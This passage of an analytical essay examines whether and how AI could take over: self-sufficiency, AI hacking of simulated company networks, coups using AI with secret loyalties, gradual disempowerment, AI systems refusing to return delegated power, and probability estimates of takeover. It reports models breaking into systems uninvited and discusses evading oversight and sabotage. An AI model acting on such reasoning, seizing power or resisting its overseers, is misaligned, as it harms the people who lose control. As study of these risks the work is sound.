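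A society that automated all its work, including its army, would almost certainly have machines able to take over, at least if they could act together. But machines might become able to take over long before then.

### Killing everyone, or only ruling

AI production adequacy is roughly the point at which AI becomes self-sufficient in Cotra's sense, meaning it could survive and keep copying itself if every human died. According to Cotra, AI systems would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and repair or replace the power supply and buildings as they wore out. To keep growing, they would eventually need new science, and they might have to protect themselves from rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

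AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would themselves stop running when the power failed. Cotra therefore treats self-sufficiency as a requirement for a takeover that ends in human extinction. Systems that neither want to survive nor need to survive to achieve their goals would not have this reason to wait, but instrumental convergence suggests that most systems with long-term goals would want to survive.

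Lasting control is different because people stay alive and can keep doing the physical work that machines can't. AI systems in power might even make people build whatever the machines needed to become self-sufficient. Cotra warns against waiting for obviously self-sufficient AI before taking precautions.

Whether AI could take over depends heavily on how many people it still needs. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI running takes tens of millions of workers. She says that if a few thousand people or fewer were enough, a takeover could depend on a handful who had been forced to help or had chosen to change sides. AI could bribe or threaten each of a thousand workers, but if it needed ten million, a general strike could stop it.

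Lee doubts that the number will fall that far soon. Many of the remaining tasks are scattered around the world, in Chilean mines, in crawl spaces and up telephone poles. A robot might do 99% of such a job, but somebody still has to be there for the other 1%. Workers also know a lot that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on what those workers know, because automating their jobs would be profitable, and that more capable AI will be better at working things out by trial and error.

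They disagree widely about timing:

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient AI within 10 years | More likely than not | Unlikely |
| Within 20 years | No figure given | Less than 10% |
| Median estimate | Within 10 years | 50 years |
| Never | No figure given | 10% or 20% |

Lee is cautious partly because delivery robots spread more slowly than he expected. Six years earlier, he saw small wheeled robots delivering lunch at George Mason University and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The robots worked and the company grew, but they still aren't everywhere. Humanoid robots are harder because they need good hands and have to run for years without constant repair. Cotra thinks their bigger problem is their brains, which are improving quickly. She also gives some weight to a stranger route, in which very intelligent systems design tiny, partly biological machines that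 copy themselves, bypassing most of today's industry.

Lee's slower forecast is more reassuring about extinction than about takeover. He accepts that an AI model could in theory run a whole society at least a decade before robots could replace everyone. It would make all the important decisions, and people with cameras and earpieces would follow its instructions. He hopes people wouldn't put up with this. If software advances as fast as Cotra expects and robots advance as slowly as Lee expects, there could be several decades in which AI is brilliant at strategy and hacking but can't maintain a power line. During those decades, people's main protection would be their ability to refuse its instructions.

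### Beating a network but failing at freelance work

AI abilities already differ widely from one kind of work to another. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) described how two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded.

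The test was harder than the AI Security Institute's earlier ones. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended network that the institute had built. The new network, Zero Energy, has stronger security. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's designers considered how attackers might get in, put the design through a security review and left no deliberate way in, so the models had to find unintended weaknesses.

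The conditions also favored the models in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes with about $50 of computing. But the institute had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking by the public versions, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error had given the model extra access at the start. A company with alert staff might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it. The test is therefore good evidence of the attacker's skill, but it provides hardly any evidence that the attack would succeed against active defenders.

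Even so, GPT-6 Astra completed only about a fifth of the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index, and the best agent failed most of them. A freelance designer would find hacking the network far harder than doing the projects. Hacking may suit AI because a computer can quickly check whether an attempt worked, which makes hacking easy to practice, whereas a client's taste is hard to score.

Ability is also uneven within hacking. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol challenges of four levels of difficulty on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates:

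| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The older model did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and the newer model did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Difficulty labels evidently don't predict very well what will be difficult for an AI system. AI might therefore learn the dangerous jobs in an economy before the easy ones.

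The result shows that a machine can be very good at hacking, one ability relevant to takeover, while remaining mediocre at paid work. It doesn't show that hacking alone would let a machine govern people, since hacking is only one of Bostrom's six abilities and the result involved a simulated company, which is far smaller and simpler than a country.

### Does ability bring power?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people who fear AI takeover confuse capability with power. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they divide the vague idea of intelligence into these two concepts. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect control of advanced AI to remain "primarily in the hands of people and organizations" and more and more human jobs to consist of controlling AI.

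dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, describes how the two sides draw the path from capability to loss of control. People worried about superintelligence treat a more capable system as a more powerful one almost by definition, so they look for ways to keep control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can intervene earlier, because laws, institutions and incentives determine how much power a capable system gets.

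In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor again argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that many of the limits on its power are outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, an AI that became a brilliant strategist overnight would still hold no government office. They also argue that AI would have to work reliably in less important roles before anybody trusted it with important decisions.

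History partly supports the distinction between intelligence and power. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, points out that if intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty. But intelligence can still matter a lot, and few people would expect someone with an IQ of 70 to become president.

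Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies better to power that somebody has to grant, such as a general's commission or a seat on a board, than to power that a system can simply take. The two OpenAI models gained administrative control of Zero Energy without anyone granting it, and Claude broke into companies' systems uninvited during the accidents of 2026. Those accidents gave the models temporary access to some computers and data, which is far from political power, but the models gained that access by skill and against the wishes of the institutions concerned.

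Institutions may also give AI too much power. Anthropic stopped asking most users to approve each of its coding agent's actions because people were approving nearly everything. Businesses can give AI more power in many such small steps, each reasonable by itself, without anyone deciding how much it should have in total. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that adoption is slower than it looks. They note that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both their forecast of slow adoption and their claim that AI progress has strict speed limits.

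"AI as Normal Technology" also predicts that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting world events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If both predictions hold, AI would have less of an advantage in strategy and manipulation than Bostrom feared. Language models have already won debates against people in controlled tests, but changing someone's opinion in an online debate is much easier than persuading a soldier to mutiny.

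Their most optimistic claim is that people can control AI without giving it the right goals, and that this doesn't seem especially hard. The 2026 accidents count both for and against it. Properly disconnecting the tests from the internet would have prevented the break-ins, and that requires no scientific breakthrough. But some of the world's leading AI companies failed to do it, and Anthropic found its cases only by searching old records.

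Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a person can consistently accept one set and reject the other. Someone who agrees that businesses will take decades to adopt AI but doubts that it is easy to control should expect a long period in which most people still have jobs and AI might be able to seize control. Slow adoption would help because many armies and power stations wouldn't be using AI, but it wouldn't stop an AI skilled at hacking from breaking into their computers.

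Defenders would have AI too. If every company and government uses it, each attacking system might face many others trying to stop it. Cold Takes replies that this balance fails if the systems on both sides have goals that differ from people's and are willing to cooperate with each other. The reply is correct, and it complicates the separation between ability and motive. Whether one AI system *could* take over depends partly on the other systems' goals, because those systems make up much of the defense. An attempt by one disloyal system would be much more likely to succeed if a thousand others were ready to join it than if they were loyal.

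AI systems could also gain power without people losing it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales mostly assumes that AI will acquire substantial power, and treats it as a separate question whether people would then be disempowered. Money and technology count as power in Bales's sense because they help with many different goals. An economy can produce more of both, though control of an army is harder to share.

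In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", much as Britain's many inventors helped it build an empire. He thinks this is a better picture than a single AI that outwits everyone. Gaining power this way would mean doing a large share of the world's work better than people do, so it would require far more automation than a coup would.

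## Can people lose control when no AI wants it?

In the first imagined country, machines do all the work, none of them has a goal beyond its task, and Parliament's decisions still take effect. Such a country is possible, but the machines' lack of other goals doesn't guarantee that it would last. A general could order them to arrest the members of Parliament. Or the members could gradually stop listening to voters, because the government no longer needed voters' work, taxes or military service.

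### A coup with few accomplices

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power, including in an established democracy. Until now, anyone attempting a coup has needed many others, such as soldiers, clerks and engineers, and each of them could refuse, stall or warn somebody. Suppose a plot needs 200 officers and each has a 98% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them cooperate is under 2%. If machines replace all but ten of them, the chance rises to about 82%. Real officers watch each other and often wait to see who is winning, so these numbers are only an illustration.

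Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could help the plotters. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into military robots, which would pass their security tests and carry out a coup once the army had deployed them. Or a few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design until they were strong enough to act. As in Kapp's case, the plotters might need to automate only a few key institutions, such as the army and the power stations.

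More obedient AI would make such a coup easier. The soldiers who wouldn't storm the Russian parliament in 1991 had values of their own, but a tool-like system ordered to clear the building would have no reason to refuse. Developers could train military systems to refuse illegal orders, but those systems would then have to weigh the law against their commanders' wishes, and people who worry about AI takeover don't want machines to overrule their commanders. One compromise is to let a system refuse an order but never act on its own initiative. A drone that refused to fly couldn't carry out a coup, but it might also refuse to fly during an invasion if it mistook a lawful order for an illegal one.

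Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties and wider access to the most capable systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical functions from several independent suppliers, so that no single company could corrupt all of it. These measures would also help against misaligned AI, because plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize the country, and once they had dismissed the soldiers and officials, hardly anyone would be left to restrain those systems.

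### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without anyone plotting to take it. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or boycotting a company. These systems also depend on human labor and thought, so the people who run them have reasons to keep everyone else alive, educated and reasonably cooperative. Nobody has seen a society without that dependence, so it is hard to tell how much people benefit from it.

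In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of economic output, and labor's share of output has stayed near 60% for over a century. Most people have money to spend because somebody pays them to work. If AI did the work instead, companies that kept people in charge of decisions would tend to lose to companies that didn't. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live well on dividends or benefits but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and food becomes unaffordable even as the economy grows.

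The employment figures that Bengio and colleagues reviewed for the *International AI Safety Report* showed little sign of this. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no clear link between AI and total employment, although other studies found falling demand for younger workers in the occupations most exposed to it. Those studies cover weaker systems than today's, and they measure employment rather than how much influence people have.

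Culture has depended on people in a different way, because a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems could create ideas and pass them on to each other. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users' posts and news stories about Sydney ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models behave like it. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

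*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the paper, objects that people would still choose what to watch and read. It argues that people exploited by AI would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. This correction would probably happen, but it could be slow. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape public attitudes and government policy while its customers were dying.

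### A treasury that doesn't need workers

Some governments already get most of their money from oil and other natural resources, so they depend less on taxing their citizens. Political scientists call them *rentier states*. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such governments can more easily ignore the public, and that AI could put many more governments in the same position.

Suppose that a country produces $100 billion of goods and services a year. Workers receive $60 billion of that, owners of capital receive the rest, and the state taxes all income at 30%. AI then triples output while wages fall to $3 billion:

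| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $100 billion | $300 billion |
| Wages | $60 billion | $3 billion |
| Tax revenue | $30 billion | $90 billion |
| Share of revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 1% |
| Revenue lost if everyone strikes for a month | $2.5 billion | $0.075 billion |
| Revenue lost each year if bad schools cut wages by a third | $6 billion | $0.3 billion |

A strike is expensive before automation because nothing runs without workers. Once machines do most of the work, a strike stops only the small part of production that people still do.

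This state can easily afford to look after its people. The government could now pay them the $42 billion that workers used to take home after tax and still have $48 billion left, compared with $30 billion before. But its financial reasons for looking after them have almost disappeared. If good schools cost $5 billion a year, closing them would once have lost the treasury more than it saved, but would now save nearly all of that money. A month-long strike used to cost a twelfth of the year's revenue and now costs less than a thousandth.

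The payments also give the government power over the people who receive them, since it could delay payments to a city that had voted against it. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. People who have lost their wages turn to the state for help just when they have lost much of their ability to hold it to account. Automation could also affect the police and the army. A government can't treat people too badly if its soldiers and police officers come from the same families, and replacing those forces with machines would remove that limit.

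A government might still keep schools open because voters demanded it or because ministers thought it was right. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy with good public services. But it had strong institutions before it found oil, and it still needs its workers, so it is only a partial test.

### Can votes and property hold without strikes?

Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, compares three views of what would happen to people who lost their *leverage*, meaning the power to defend arrangements that benefit them. On the "thin veneer" view, workers have rights and welfare because they could otherwise strike or revolt, so they would lose these protections soon after losing their leverage. On the "deep utopia" view, which Leicht attributes to Mechanize, societies give away more as they get richer, and AI will make a good life so cheap that supporting everyone will be easy.

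Leicht defends a "thick veneer" view between these two. Laws, habits and shared values would keep institutions working for some time after full automation, but would then decay. By the time people noticed, they would no longer have the leverage to rebuild them. Taxpayers today support unemployment benefits partly because they can imagine losing their own jobs. The owners of an automated economy would find that harder to imagine, and might come to see everyone else as freeloaders.

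Leicht doubts that low cost would protect the payments, and points out that the United States cut its foreign aid even though the sums were small. People wouldn't have much leverage as customers either. A government that gives them money to spend could instead leave it with the owners, who would spend it themselves.

The foreign aid example is weaker than it looks because the people who received the aid couldn't vote in American elections. Pensioners are a better comparison. They can't strike, yet governments in rich democracies are often afraid to cut their pensions because they vote in large numbers. So votes give people some power even when they have no labor to withhold. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and among officials and police officers who would enforce a court ruling in pensioners' favor. Nobody knows whether votes would count for as much if nearly everyone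 had no labor to withhold and machines enforced the law.

Leicht doesn't estimate how long the decay would take, and thinks technology isn't currently heading toward full automation. The argument is therefore a reason to strengthen institutions in advance, but we can't infer from it whether they would last five years or a hundred.

Owning property might also protect people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between them might push their pay down to the cost of running them, or governments could tax their wages heavily. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal study of liability for AI agents, notes that governments could tax and redistribute the assets of AI-run corporations, but adds that other kinds of disempowerment would need political remedies.

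These are good reasons to think that *some* people would stay rich. They are much less reassuring for anyone who owns little, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that economic power would become highly concentrated. It mainly disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about whether the few remaining owners and leaders would also lose power. Even great wealth doesn't always preserve influence. England's landed aristocracy was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began, but lost power to entrepreneurs.

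People might also resist long before any of this happened. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that stories of gradual disempowerment include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out protest, conflict and changes of mind. Jedlička expects some of the greatest upheaval to come from people *anticipating* advanced AI. Just as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to, workers who expect to become powerless may act while they are still needed.

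Plenty of historical evidence supports Jedlička's objection, but it depends on timing. Strikes and protests work best while employers and governments still need people. If Leicht is right, the worst effects would appear only after that need has ended, so the resistance would have to come from people who feared a loss of control they hadn't yet experienced.

### Would loyal machines warn people?

If AI systems were truthful and did what their users wanted, they could warn people who were losing control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that national leaders and the heads of AI companies would ask for such warnings and act on them, since few people want to lose their own power. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so they could probably agree on limits. The essay's guess is that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme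 concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Competition might make a warning hard to act on. Suppose two rival groups each have a powerful AI system. One asks its system to make the group as strong as possible, while the other asks for the same thing but adds the condition that people stay in charge. If the stronger group always destroys the weaker one, the careful group loses, and the people in the winning group may no longer be in charge of it.

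Whether a group can afford to keep people in charge depends on how much this slows its growth and whether both groups can survive. If the two groups start with equal resources, and the careless one grows by 10% a year while the careful one grows by 9%, the careful group will still have about 39% of their combined resources after fifty years. If the careful group grows by only 5%, it will have about 9%. Keeping people in charge could therefore be sustainable in a peaceful world but disastrous in an arms race.

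A warning also helps only people who can act on it. An honest assistant could tell a citizen of the country in the table how little a strike would cost the treasury, but that wouldn't make the strike cost any more. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would argue and bargain on people's behalf. These could help a lot if governments had to listen to them. Otherwise, they would face the same problem as the people they represented. A delegate trained to obey the law might also refuse to help with an illegal protest, even if protest was the only leverage people had left.

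### Is a peaceful handover a takeover?

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize points out that "AI takeover" suggests a violent revolt but could also describe a peaceful transition in which AI systems gain legal rights and people hire them to run society. He objects to AI seizing power by force, but thinks a voluntary handover would probably be good, or at least not wrong, because people would have agreed to it and automation would make it easy to provide for them. They could live on investments, welfare, gifts, help from relatives, or jobs such as childcare where customers prefer a human.

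Barnett is right that the two cases are morally different. A takeover happens against people's will, so a handover they freely chose isn't a takeover. But people can change their minds, and their children may never have agreed. Barnett once described a handover that goes badly, in which people retire and keep their official titles while the AI systems' values slowly drift, until the systems stop obeying them. He still considers this his best guess at how AI could go wrong.

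*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* offers a useful test. People are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence *and* have no realistic way to get it back, so delegating work or depending on machines isn't enough. Suppose that a country votes to let AI systems run its ministries, and thirty years later votes to put people back in charge:

- **The systems hand the ministries back.** The country had only delegated the work.
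- **The systems refuse.** They are now holding power against people's will, which makes it a takeover, however friendly the beginning was.
- **The systems would hand them back, but nobody can run the ministries without them.** People have lost control even though no AI took it from them.

The last case is disempowerment but not a takeover, and looking for a machine with bad motives would not help fix it. There is already some very small-scale evidence that people can lose skills this way. According to Bengio and colleagues, one study found that three months after clinicians started using AI, they were about 6% worse at detecting tumors without it. A ministry could guard against this by having people regularly do the work themselves, as airline pilots practice flying by hand, but it would have to pay for work that machines could do more cheaply.

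A peaceful handover could also turn into a takeover later. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine robots that gain legal rights, take nearly all the jobs, and come to outnumber people as both customers and voters. Farming becomes less profitable than covering the land with solar panels. Most humans starve, though nobody set out to kill them, and the machines kill those who revolt, by then keeping power by force. The story requires people to make many bad choices first, including giving robots the vote, and they could refuse to make any of them.

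Full automation would threaten people's control whatever the machines wanted, because people would depend on them and have little left to bargain with. A coup would need far less automation, while gradual disempowerment would probably require machines to replace most paid work. Either could happen even if the machines were proven to have no goals of their own.

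## How should the two be forecast and tested?

Somebody who expects machines to do all human work by some date needs several more estimates before saying how likely a takeover is. People often skip this and use one forecast in place of the other. The following numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them:

- There is a 50% chance of full automation by the date.
- There is a 60% chance that some AI system could by then make a serious attempt at taking over.
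- If a system is that capable, there is a 10% chance that it has the motive.
- If it has both, there is a 50% chance that it tries and succeeds.

The chance of a takeover is the product of the last three numbers, or 3%. Using the automation forecast as a takeover forecast would give a figure about 17 times too high. The opposite mistake is to cut the first number to 5% because robots are clumsy and then stop worrying about takeover, even though the 60% might barely change.

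The last two numbers are conditional probabilities, estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. The 10% is about systems capable of taking over. A count of all the AI in use today would provide very little evidence about it, because the count would consist largely of spam filters and translation programs.

So far the motive has nothing to do with automation. Now suppose that the training that makes systems good at long jobs also makes the motive likelier. To include this, we have to split the 60%. Say there is a 90% chance of a capable system if all labor is automated and a 30% chance if it isn't, which still averages 60%. Then raise the chance of the motive to 30%, but only where training has produced full automation:

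| | Motive unrelated to automation | Training for long jobs makes the motive likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the motive in a capable system, with full automation | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of the motive in a capable system, without it | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of takeover, with full automation | 4.5% | 13.5% |
| Chance of takeover, without it | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Chance of takeover overall | 3% | 7.5% |

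Even in the first column, takeover is three times as likely with full automation as without it, because automation goes along with capability. In the second column, it is nine times as likely. So the two forecasts can be strongly linked and still differ greatly. A forecaster who believed in the link but kept multiplying by 10% would get 3% instead of 7.5%.

The first column also shows which news should change a forecast most. If people learned that full automation was certain, the chance of takeover would rise from 3% to 4.5%. If they learned instead that any system capable of takeover would have the motive, it would rise to 30%. (Coups by people and gradual disempowerment need separate estimates, since neither requires a machine with a motive.)

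### Six steps to a catastrophe

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, roughly an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. He considered systems that can plan and that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power.

In 2023, a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, gave their own numbers for the same steps. Each step assumes that the ones above it are true:

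| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
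| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Overall** | **about 5%** | **1%** |

Carlsmith's argument doesn't include full automation as a step. The first two steps are mostly about what systems can do, and the third and fourth are about whether they will seek power and whether people will deploy them anyway. His 20% doubt about incentives came mainly from the possibility, described by Drexler, that collections of specialized systems would do the work. He gave the third step only a 40% probability, partly because training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. On the fifth step, he noted that $1 trillion in damage is about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, which is still very far from the end of human control.

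If the first two steps were certain and Carlsmith's other 2021 numbers stayed the same, the total risk would be about 10%. So progress in AI abilities alone could at most roughly double his estimate, and any larger increase would have to come from the later steps.

The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith about the first three steps but much less worried overall. They thought capable systems were likely and safe ones hard to build, but they expected people to prevent or contain the damage. They also thought disempowerment was less certain to be a catastrophe, which is largely a disagreement about values.

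Carlsmith warned that this method can make the total too low. Forecasters may fail to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened, and so treat the steps as less correlated than they are. They may also hesitate to give any step a very high probability, which lowers the total with every step added. The superforecasters' probabilities for the individual steps multiply to about 0.2%, but they gave 1% for the whole argument. Carlsmith's own total stayed about the same when he cut the argument to three steps, but it ranged from about 1% to 40% when he tried low and high values for each step.

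Soares objected that the list consists of things that must all go wrong, when it may be more natural to list things that must all go right. If safety needs five successes and each has a 90% chance, the chance of failure is about 41%, even though each estimate sounds optimistic. Neither list is wrong in itself, but a forecaster who gets very different answers from the two should distrust both answers.

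Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. In November 2025, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology AI companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. The later figure has no deadline and isn't limited to the six steps, so it is hard to tell how much his view of power-seeking had changed.

### What researchers expect

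The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *High-level machine intelligence* means that unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labor* means that they could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both are about what is feasible, whether or not anybody adopts it. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first survey, of 352 researchers. The 2023 survey had 2,778, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compare all three:

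| Survey | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Even chance of full automation of labor | Median chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 5% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |

The forecast dates for automating every task (2047) and every occupation (2116) are about 70 years apart, which is strange because machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Different respondents answered the two questions, and Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap. It may come from the wording, or from the specific occupations that respondents had to think about first. Any single date quoted from these surveys for when AI will do all human work therefore depends on which question is used.

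Between 2022 and 2023 the two forecast dates moved earlier by 13 and 48 years. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed the same, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. Researchers as a group had come to expect automation much sooner without becoming more pessimistic about its outcome. This is only weak support for the view that the forecasts are separate, because respondents answered the question about outcomes assuming that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, so a shorter wait gave them no obvious reason to change their answer.

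The survey also asked researchers directly about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Of those asked about AI causing it in any way, 47% gave at least a 10% chance. Of a different group, asked about it happening because people couldn't control advanced AI, 51% did. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. The difference between the groups is small, but it suggests that the exact numbers are unreliable. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which the public's estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked.

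One survey question came close to measuring motive. Respondents judged how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median below an even chance, and most arguments that AI might seize control depend on it. But the question didn't cover how strong the tendency would be or whether it would be directed at people.

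### The newer forecasts

Most recent surveys have focused on ability. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel surveyed in April and May 2026. It defines artificial general intelligence as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100 and, if so, expected it by 2050.

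Other groups expect similar abilities much sooner. In a 2025 survey described in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median date for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task was 2030. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives a little under a 30% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, up from about 15%. The estimate rose mainly because new models did better than expected on large software projects. That is a good reason to expect automated research sooner, but not to double the estimated probability of takeover.

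Later results can show whether these forecasts are accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed. In the 2026 survey, experts expected that by the end of the year the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

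Experts have tended to underestimate how quickly AI's abilities would improve, at least on these tests, and people can correct for that. Nobody can correct a forecast of takeover in the same way. Estimates of that risk also differ far more. In an earlier project by the Forecasting Research Institute, 22 forecasters who disagreed about AI risk discussed it with each other. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found a median of about 50% among people who had chosen to attend a talk on the subject at Harvard. Its question was adapted from one to which AI researchers had given a median of 5%.

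### Does anyone ask the same person both questions?

None of these surveys reports how a person's forecast of automation relates to the same person's forecast of takeover. The nearest attempt is *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), which examined whether people who were cautious about the date of high-level machine intelligence were also cautious about which occupations could be automated, but both questions concern automation. Koçak and colleagues analyzed podcast guests' arguments about jobs and about extinction as separate debates, and compared different speakers within each.

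The AI Impacts data could partly fill the gap. Most respondents in 2023 answered one question about the timing of automation, and all answered the question about long-run outcomes. The anonymized answers are public, so a researcher could check in an afternoon whether respondents who expect automation early also expect worse outcomes.

A correlation between people's answers wouldn't prove that the events are connected. People who think a lot about AI risk may have picked up both beliefs from the same friends. Carlsmith admitted that the people he talked to most about these issues were heavily selected for being worried, and Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher chances of extremely bad outcomes.

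A better survey would ask each person for two conditional forecasts, such as the chance of takeover by 2060 if machines can do all human work by 2040, and the chance if they can't. Someone who believes automation and takeover are linked would give different answers, such as 4.5% and 1.5%, rather than 3% for both. A third question, about the chance that capable systems would have the motive to seize control, would show where the link comes from. Forecasters can answer such questions. In a pilot by METR (2025), 8 experts and 10 superforecasters estimated, for instance, how likely AI progress was to become more than three times faster if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027.

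### Thresholds for ability, arguments about goals

Companies that test their models already treat the two questions separately, at least on paper. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks, most of them voluntary, describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve.

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, the company could still use a model that crossed its threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher. But it had to argue in writing that it had identified the main risks from the model pursuing misaligned goals and had reduced them to an acceptable level. A test of ability therefore determined when Anthropic had to make an argument about the model's motives, but the test result couldn't serve as that argument.

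Anthropic practiced making such an argument in its 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4. The company judged the risk that the model's own misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe to be very low but not completely negligible. It was moderately confident that the model had no consistent, dangerous goals and that it couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without being caught. It didn't think these two claims were enough by themselves, so it also went through the most plausible ways the model could do harm. METR reviewed the report and agreed with its overall conclusion, but not with all of the reasoning.

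By February 2026 the threshold had become hard to apply. Anthropic didn't conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed it, but the case was unclear enough that the company wrote a full sabotage report anyway, and again found the risk very low. Its wider risk report later that year had a separate section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. This approach seems sensible, since the argument about goals is useful whether or not a model has crossed the threshold.

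The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes the same distinction. Developers can sign the code, which dates from July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It names loss of control as one of the risks they must assess, and it sorts the sources of such risks into three groups:

- **Capabilities** include automating AI research, long-term planning and evading human oversight.
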